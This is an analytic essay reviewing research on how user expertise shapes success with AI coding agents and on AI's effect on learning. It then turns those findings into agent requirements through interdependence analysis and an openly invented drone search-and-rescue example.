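Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they tended to correct the agent or it tended to correct them.

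The rating describes a person's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the unusual case it gets wrong. But a senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

The model also classified each session by whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The analysis of success left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

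Another classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

Experts got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output from the agent, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from what the two groups were doing. When Anthropic allowed for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that makes about 41% more actions and 63% more output, whereas the raw figures are 140% and more than 400%. (The adjusted figures may be too low, because one thing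 expertise does is let people take on more valuable work.)

Experts also succeeded more often:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. A designer might therefore gain more by helping novices gain a working understanding of the subject than by finding experts to use the agent.

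A session counts as running into trouble if it shows evidence such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it fails without the agent writing any code. Among sessions that ran into trouble and then failed, nearly half of the novices' were abandoned, compared with between a quarter and a third for intermediate users and above. Anthropic takes this as a sign that novices give up sooner, though the transcripts don't record why a session ended.

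### One transcript, two ratings

Experts may choose different tasks. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and kept people in software jobs separate from everyone else. The success rates in the table include these adjustments. But two tasks of the same kind and value can still differ in difficulty, and the value estimate also comes from a model that read the transcript.

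A harder problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. Suppose expertise makes no difference to the code, and novices and experts both end up with working code 60% of the time. If novices have the agent test the code in a quarter of their sessions and experts do so in half, and nothing else counts as evidence, novices reach verified success 15% of the time and experts 30%, which is about the gap Anthropic found.

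The gap in partial success is harder to explain this way because partial success doesn't require hard evidence. Still, a model may be more likely to rate a user as an expert when the session ends well. Some of the overlap works in the opposite direction, because correcting the agent makes a user look more expert but also counts as a sign that something went wrong.

Anthropic checked its classifiers against other records. For example, over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code showed code changes. These checks make labelling errors less likely, but they don't make the two ratings independent.

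Occupation, which the model also inferred from the transcript, made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. An agent would therefore do better to adapt to its partner's expertise than to their job title. However, success means achieving one's own goal, so lawyers with simple scripts and engineers with complicated ones can have the same success rate.

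### Experience with the tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sorts people by how many sessions they have had with Claude Code and doesn't measure their expertise in the task.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) If interruptions are independent, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 31% of four-turn sessions, and a newer user in 19%.

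Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting fits this explanation: to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Correcting the agent takes knowledge of the task as well as familiarity with the agent.

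Experienced users may not have lost much protection when they gave up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. On most plans, Claude Code now starts without step-by-step approval, so a high rate of auto-approval will no longer indicate that users chose it.

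The comparison also mixes learning with selection. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users are probably better programmers than the average newcomer, and they may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. People who disliked the agent would have left long before reaching that point. The study therefore doesn't show that a particular person will supervise differently after 750 sessions.

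The agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments and some of its questions may be unnecessary.

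People seem to watch complex work less closely. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. So complexity often leads people to give an agent more freedom, although many researchers recommend the opposite.

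### Experts who worked more slowly

To find out how much an agent helps, researchers have to compare people working with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

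Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer compared it to a new contributor to the project, and another gave the example of an odd-looking line that had to stay so that older data would still work.

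The developers were experts at the task, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Lack of practice with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because those who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. With only 16 developers, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of practice.

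Familiarity with the task mattered more. AI slowed the same developers more on tasks they rated themselves expert at than on less familiar ones. One developer, who was working for the first time with Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern moderate. They collected the ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and warn against relying on any single comparison within the trial.

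These models are now far out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The change in completion time for each group was:

| Developers | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

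Both later estimates are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves two hours out of ten, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving.

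METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their time hard to measure. METR nevertheless judged in its progress report for that month that newer models materially speed developers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected it to help substantially. Developers who hand over the right tasks may therefore save more time than the average.

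Surveys give much larger figures. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI use in early 2026, the median worker reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have learned to use the tools well, or people who gain more may use them more. These workers may also be wrong about their gains, as the developers in the first trial were. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

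### Why beginners can gain more and still do worse

In other trials, less skilled people gained the most from AI, which narrowed the gap between workers. Becker and colleagues cite four earlier studies with this result. In one of them, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. Based on how the benefit varied between programmers, the researchers suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers.

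*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a similar result from a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real products. The experiment randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. Researchers without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups balanced the two better when they had AI. People with little experience in product development could use the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

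These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that expertise pays off, but they measure different things. The trials measure how much better people do with AI than without it. Anthropic measured how well people do with AI, and had no comparison without it. Suppose that a newcomer and a long-time maintainer of a program each have to fix the same bug:

| | Without the agent | With the agent | Change |
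|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 50% shorter |
| Maintainer | 60 minutes | 71 minutes | 19% longer |

With the agent, the newcomer finishes two hours sooner and the maintainer finishes 11 minutes later, but the maintainer is still much faster than the newcomer. Claude Code's records contain only the times with the agent (the middle column). Those times help a designer who wants to know whether a beginner can finish a job with the agent, but an employer deciding who should get access to one needs the difference it makes to each person's time (the last column).

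The tasks also differed. The programmers in Peng and colleagues' study all had the same well-defined job, with automatic tests to show whether the program worked. The AI could supply most of the skill a beginner lacked, and the beginner needed little judgement to recognise a good answer. In a typical Claude Code session, the user has to decide what to build and whether the result is right. Expertise probably matters more there because the agent can't supply it as easily. The Procter & Gamble experiment partly supports this explanation, because AI mainly helped people produce better ideas and did less to help them pick the best one.

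An agent can also slow down people who already know what to do. The METR developers could often have written the code themselves in the time it took to explain the problem and repair the answer. This extra work should shrink as agents become more reliable, which may be why the original developers seem to have done better in the second trial. But a better agent doesn't guarantee that weaker partners will gain most. Among the laboratory teams that played a console game, the less skilled ones were hurt most when a capable AI joined, because they coordinated badly with it.

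Nobody has yet measured all of this in one experiment. The trials used different generations of AI models, and "less skilled" meant a less experienced programmer in one study and someone new to product development in another. Complete novices may gain less than people with some knowledge because they can't tell the agent what they need. Anthropic's figures on abandoned sessions are consistent with that, but they can't confirm it without a comparison group.

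### Does relying on an agent slow learning?

All these comparisons treat a person's skill as fixed. But a junior developer who uses an agent every day may learn faster from its explanations, or learn less because the agent does the work she would have learned from.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had to write two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

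The engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which was not significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them without help, which may be how they learned to find them.

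The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Anthropic, where the research was done, describes six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
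| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Those who had the AI write everything finished two and a half minutes faster than those who asked only about concepts but scored 26 points lower.

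People chose how to use the AI, and those who already understood more may have asked better questions, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations would have raised everyone's score to 69%. The groups were also tiny. The quiz came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted for months.

The assistant's design may also matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares three ways of learning programming with AI. Learners who used a tutor combined with a workbench, where they wrote, ran and repaired their own code, averaged 68% on a later test. The average was 61.5% with an ordinary language model and 49.8% with a model that taught through conversation. So telling a model to act as a teacher isn't enough to improve learning. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of around 30 points, and the comparison doesn't show how people would have done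 without AI.

Evidence on whether people learn while working with AI is mixed. Most of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function until they understood why it was there. The developers also no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or libraries, and asked them mainly about business rules, project conventions and system design. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. However, people may find it hard to tell whether they have learned to do something alone or can only do it with AI.

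*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a larger study, followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study links to AI use was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The study suggests that the elite programmers used AI to supplement their practice, while many others used it as a replacement. Since qualifying requires performing well without AI, the contests may also have filtered out people who had come to depend on it. The programmers chose how to practise, so differences in talent or motivation could also explain the result.

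*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that ordinary usage records show how people use the skill they already have, but reveal little about whether they are gaining more. If the model that reads Claude Code transcripts rates a user as a novice in January and as an intermediate in June, she may have learned the subject or how to phrase a request. To find out which, somebody has to test her without the agent.

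What she learns affects the team as well as her career. In the earlier example of a partner who checks each part of an agent's work, a team with a beginner who noticed half the mistakes completed 60% of four-part tasks. If a year of practice taught the beginner to notice three-quarters of them, the team would complete 72%. If the agent did all the debugging instead, it might save time every day that year, but the team could still be completing only 60% at the end of it.

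## How are these findings turned into a specification?

An engineer building an agent for a rescue team has to decide what it must do before knowing who will be on duty or how complex the next search will be. Research on teamwork offers general advice, such as giving everyone a clear role, but little of it specifies what to build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes interdependence analysis, which designers can use to turn a list of what each team member needs from the others into requirements for the agent.

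### Who can do the task, and who can help?

The analysis starts from what Johnson and colleagues call capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do a job alone. A robot that fetches a soda has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it, and have enough battery for the trip. If it lacks any of these, it depends on somebody else.

A dependency is "hard" if the job can't go ahead without help, and "soft" if it can but help would make it faster or more reliable. Telling a colleague that it has started to rain is an example of soft dependency, as were the expert drone pilot's unrequested updates in the simulator. In the researchers' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

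Designers first break the work into tasks and subtasks, and write down the capacities that each one requires. They then list the possible ways to share out each task, with one member performing it and the others supporting. Finally, they give everyone a colour:

| Colour | The performer | A supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
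| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to help, for example by lifting the other end |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Help would be useful where a yellow performer is next to a yellow supporter, while a green performer next to a red supporter can work alone.

The designers derive three types of requirement for each kind of help they decide to support. Observability means team members can see what they need to know about each other's status and the task, though too much information can be as harmful as too little. Predictability means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence each other through orders, suggestions or warnings. All three apply in both directions, so the agent must also be able to observe the person.

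Johnson and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could often tell from a picture. For the robot to use that help, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask before going on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong's solution was a handheld device that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

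Each solution can create new dependencies. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to repeat the analysis after every important change.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, and one task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Every command took at least half a second to have a visible effect.

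Based on the analysis, the engineers divided the work differently for each part of the task. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the engineers concentrated on making it walk reliably by itself. They left recognising the hose to the operator, who did it easily. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand reliably, so the engineers let both of them try.

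The method was most useful when the engineers tried to automate the grasp. They recorded a successful attempt as a script and played it back, but the replay often failed. The robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The engineers first let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but the operator still had to start again after a failure. They then let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the contest, the team ran 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task. Only half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight.

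The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging but doesn't show how much the analysis contributed, since the teams differed in many other ways. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the analysis. They also rated only one human operator, but a column in the table can stand for a category of people as well as an individual, so designers can give novices and experts separate columns.

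### A constructed example: searching for a missing hiker

Suppose a mountain rescue team uses a drone to look for a missing hiker. An AI agent flies the drone and marks warm spots that its thermal camera picks up. A human operator decides which spots might be the hiker and sends a crew on foot. This example and its numbers are invented.

The operator may be a novice who has just finished a weekend course or an expert with years of search experience. The search may be a simple one, covering one open hillside in steady weather, or a complex one, covering four sites with a storm approaching, so the team has to keep reconsidering which site to search next.

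These are the ratings when the agent takes the lead:

| Task | Agent | Help from a novice | Help from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the search pattern | Reliable | None | None |
| Tell a person from a deer or a warm rock | Unreliable | Improves reliability if she also sees an ordinary photo | Improves reliability |
| Choose the next site as the weather changes | Unreliable | None | Improves reliability |
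| Send the crew | Can't do it | Operator has to do it | Operator has to do it |

Both operators can help the agent recognise a person. They need to see the image, know that the agent will wait for an answer before moving on, and be able to send the drone back for another look. The novice can't read a thermal image well, so the agent has to show her a photo too and explain why it marked the spot.

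Only the expert can improve the choice of site. She needs to see which ground the drone has covered and where it plans to go next, and to be able to change the plan. Giving the novice the same controls would add little, because she doesn't know which plan is better. With a novice, the agent should ask the search coordinator, an experienced person who oversees the operation by radio.

Together with some invented limits, this gives the following requirements:

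| | One hillside, steady weather | Four sites, changing weather |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Show a photo, a thermal image and the reason for each mark. Raise at most 10 false alarms an hour. | The same, and within 30 seconds of a new forecast, tell her what has changed and what to do now. Send any new plan to the coordinator for approval. |
| **Expert** | Show the thermal image and its position on the map. Give reasons only on request. Raise at most 30 false alarms an hour. | The same, and within 30 seconds of a new forecast, show which sites it affects and the flight time left. Propose a new plan that she can approve or redraw. |

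The limits on false alarms are based on how long the operator takes to check one. If the operator can spend ten minutes of each hour on false alarms, a novice who needs a minute for each can check 10 an hour, while an expert who needs 20 seconds can check 30. The agent must therefore be better at its own taskwork when its partner is a novice.

Other requirements are the same in all four cells. The agent must mark at least 95% of the people who come into the camera's view, because nobody looks at the images it doesn't mark, so even an expert can't correct its misses. The drone must also turn back with 20% of its battery left, show its position at all times and stop when told to.

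The operator's skill changes how the agent presents a sighting and how many false alarms it may raise. The complexity of the search determines whether the agent has to report changes and propose new plans. Who approves a new plan depends on both, since only complex searches require this approval and the approver differs between novices and experts. A designer who listed the requirements for novices and for complex searches separately could easily miss this requirement.

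Asking the coordinator also creates a new dependency, much like the one on the guide dog. The coordinator may be busy or out of radio contact, so the specification needs a rule for when no answer comes. For example, after three minutes without an answer, the agent could keep to the old plan but skip any site where the wind has become too strong to fly.

### What published lists leave out

Published lists of requirements rarely make such distinctions. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) contains one of the most concrete lists, with 36 requirements for agents that would replace an airliner's second pilot or assist astronauts on the way to Mars, where a message from Earth can take 20 minutes to arrive. Tokadlı and Dorneich based the list on interviews with four pilots and two former astronauts, simulator studies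 with 20 pilots and 44 other participants, and 12 recent publications.

Only one of the 36 requirements mentions people's level of experience, and it calls for training suited to that level. No requirement makes the agent behave differently with a novice, although one has it monitor its teammates' performance when deciding who should do what. The researchers point out that novice pilots would no longer learn by flying beside an expert, and that something would have to replace this apprenticeship.

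The list covers the state of the task in more detail. Nine requirements mention emergencies, anomalies or other abnormal situations. One is that the agent must be able to write a new procedure when no existing one fits. But an abnormal situation isn't necessarily complex. A single failed sensor may be simple to deal with, while a normal approach to a busy airport involves many steps that depend on each other.

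None of the seven requirements for the interface specifies which display to use at which workload, although Tokadlı and Dorneich's own results suggest that the better display depends on workload. In the space study, people worked with an assistant on a simulated Mars station. One version gave all its information in a single place, as text and speech. The other also showed its actions graphically across the whole display. People solved problems faster with the single-place version when they had little to do, and with the graphical version when they had a lot to do.

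Most of the requirements are also too general to test. One is that the agent "shall be capable of identifying the situation", without stating which situations or how often it must be right. The researchers intend the list as a starting point for more detailed requirements and note that it still needs validation. A designer could turn the requirement for a situation report into something like "After reading the report, 90% of pilots in their first year must name the failed system within 20 seconds."

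Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No “AI” in Teams*, pay more attention to differences between people. Their report for ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, opens with a rescue team much like the one in the hiker example. After a storm, a driver, a navigator and a medic look for victims with the help of two AIs, one in a drone and one in a ground vehicle. The researchers recommend that an AI store information about each teammate's skills and mental abilities, keep it up to date, and use it to help assign tasks. The AI could also estimate how likely a person is to complete the next task.

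They also cover complexity, and recognise that a task's complexity and a person's knowledge both affect how demanding the task is. But the report doesn't specify what an AI should do for a novice but not for an expert. It also deliberately omits taskwork, so it has no equivalent of the 95% detection requirement.

Some of the proposed measurements may not be practical. The report suggests that an AI could use signals such as heart rate to judge how stressed or overloaded someone is. But it also cites serious criticism that these signals vary so much between people and situations that they can be meaningless without context.

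The National Academies committee's 2022 report contains 57 research objectives for the next 15 years. They are research topics, so an agent can't be tested against them, but several concern a partner's skill. The committee wants methods for fitting explanations to what a person already knows, and wants AI systems to consider their teammates' expertise when answering questions. But it doubts that an AI will soon know its teammates as well as the members of a good basketball team know each other, including how they are doing on a particular day.

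In discussing complexity, the committee mainly distinguishes routine conditions from unexpected ones. It found few methods for working out in detail how people and AI should interact, and named later versions of Johnson's approach among the promising ones.

### Testing all four cells

Testers of the hiker specification should first define who counts as a novice and who counts as an expert. They could measure skill by how many people each operator finds in a set of aerial images, rather than by job title. They should describe the searches by the number of sites, how much the choice of one site depends on the others, and how often the forecast changes, not by how long earlier operators took.

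The testers then need results for both kinds of operator on both kinds of search. They also need to know how well the operator and the agent do separately. For the operator alone, the agent is off and she flies the drone by remote control. For the agent alone, the crew simply goes wherever the agent is most confident. Suppose an early version of the agent, which gives everyone the brief display meant for experts, finds the hiker within an hour this often:

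| Operator and search | Operator alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one hillside | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| Expert, one hillside | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| Novice, four sites | 20% | 55% | 48% |
| Expert, four sites | 60% | 55% | 78% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 76% |

On average, the team does better than either member alone. But in a complex search, the novice and the agent together do worse than the agent alone, perhaps because the novice dismisses real sightings. A specification that only set a target for the average would allow this, so it should require the team to do better than either member alone at every combination of human skill and task complexity.

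The novices in the test must be real people, not simulated ones. The agent's developers can't take their place, because they already know what its messages mean. A volunteer who has practised with the agent for an afternoon may no longer be a novice either.

Such a test needs many operators. In the table, the expert's advantage over the novice grows from 6 points on one hillside to 30 points across four sites. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 24-point increase at the usual significance level, the testers need about 85 searches in each cell. If every operator flies one search of each kind, in random order, they need about 170 operators. Detecting a 10-point increase would take nearly 500 searches per cell.

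Confirming that the novice makes the agent worse would be harder still, because telling 48% from 55% takes about 800 searches in each condition. The testers would learn more from each search if they recorded every sighting and counted the real ones the operator rejected and the false ones she accepted. The designers could also use these counts to see what to fix.

The complex search in the example has two kinds of added complexity, more sites and changing weather. If the novices fail, the testers can't tell which was responsible. Adding a search of four sites in steady weather and a search of one hillside in changing weather would separate their effects but double the number of cells.

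Some searches should also include an agent failure, such as a camera that stops detecting people in warm sunshine. The National Academies committee describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works but leaves people more dependent on it when something fails. A novice who has never searched without the agent may be especially vulnerable. Testers should repeat at least part of the test after every major model update, because changing the agent can change how people respond to it.

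### One agent for everyone, or an adaptive one?

Suppose the designers respond to the poor result by adding the guided display from the novice requirements, with photos and reasons. They test both displays with both kinds of operator in complex searches:

| Operator | Guided display | Brief display |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 70% | 48% |
| Expert | 72% | 78% |

The simplest solution is to give everyone the guided display. The success rate of the expert's team falls by 6 points, but both teams now do better than either of their members alone. If half the operators are novices, the average success rate is 71%. An adaptive agent that always chose the right display would reach 74%.

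A real agent will sometimes choose wrongly. Mistaking a novice for an expert lowers the success rate by 22 points, while mistaking an expert for a novice lowers it by only 6. If the agent misjudges a share e of both groups, its average success rate in percent is

74 − 14e

so it beats the guided display only if it misjudges fewer than about 21% of operators. If four-fifths of the operators are novices, the limit falls to about 6%. Because the two mistakes differ so much in their consequences, the agent should switch to the brief display only when it is at least 79% sure that the operator is an expert.

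An agent that infers skill from behaviour alone may not be able to do that. Estimates of real players' abilities in the kitchen game were often wrong, so an agent that guesses skill from a few decisions could easily do worse than one that treats everyone as a novice.

Underestimating a partner may also hurt performance more than overestimating one, as it did for the chess agents, so designers can't assume it's safe to treat everyone as a beginner. They have to test each version of the agent with the partners it wasn't meant for, which is one reason an adaptive agent takes more testing.

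Another option is to let people set the level of automation themselves. A 2021 review cited by the National Academies committee found that this generally gave better results for performance, workload and user preference than leaving the choice to the system, but the review had few studies to draw on. Busy operators may also have no time to change a setting. Other researchers recommend a mixture of the two that depends partly on the person's competence.

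In the hiker example, the operator could choose her display before the search, when she has time. But a novice who overestimates her skill would choose the brief display, which is the more serious mistake. The rescue team could avoid this by keeping the guided display as the default and letting operators switch to the brief one after passing a short test. If the test has 30 images, and experts get 90% right and novices 70%, then with a pass mark of 25, about 7% of experts would fail and about 8% of novices would pass.

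If half the operators are novices, this raises the average success rate from 71% to about 73%. If four-fifths are novices, the rate doesn't improve, because the few novices who pass by luck lose about as much as all the experts gain. Raising the pass mark to 27 would add only about half a percentage point, which is hardly worth the work of building and testing a second display. Operators would also have to retake the test periodically, since a novice may improve with practice or may learn little while the agent does the hard part.
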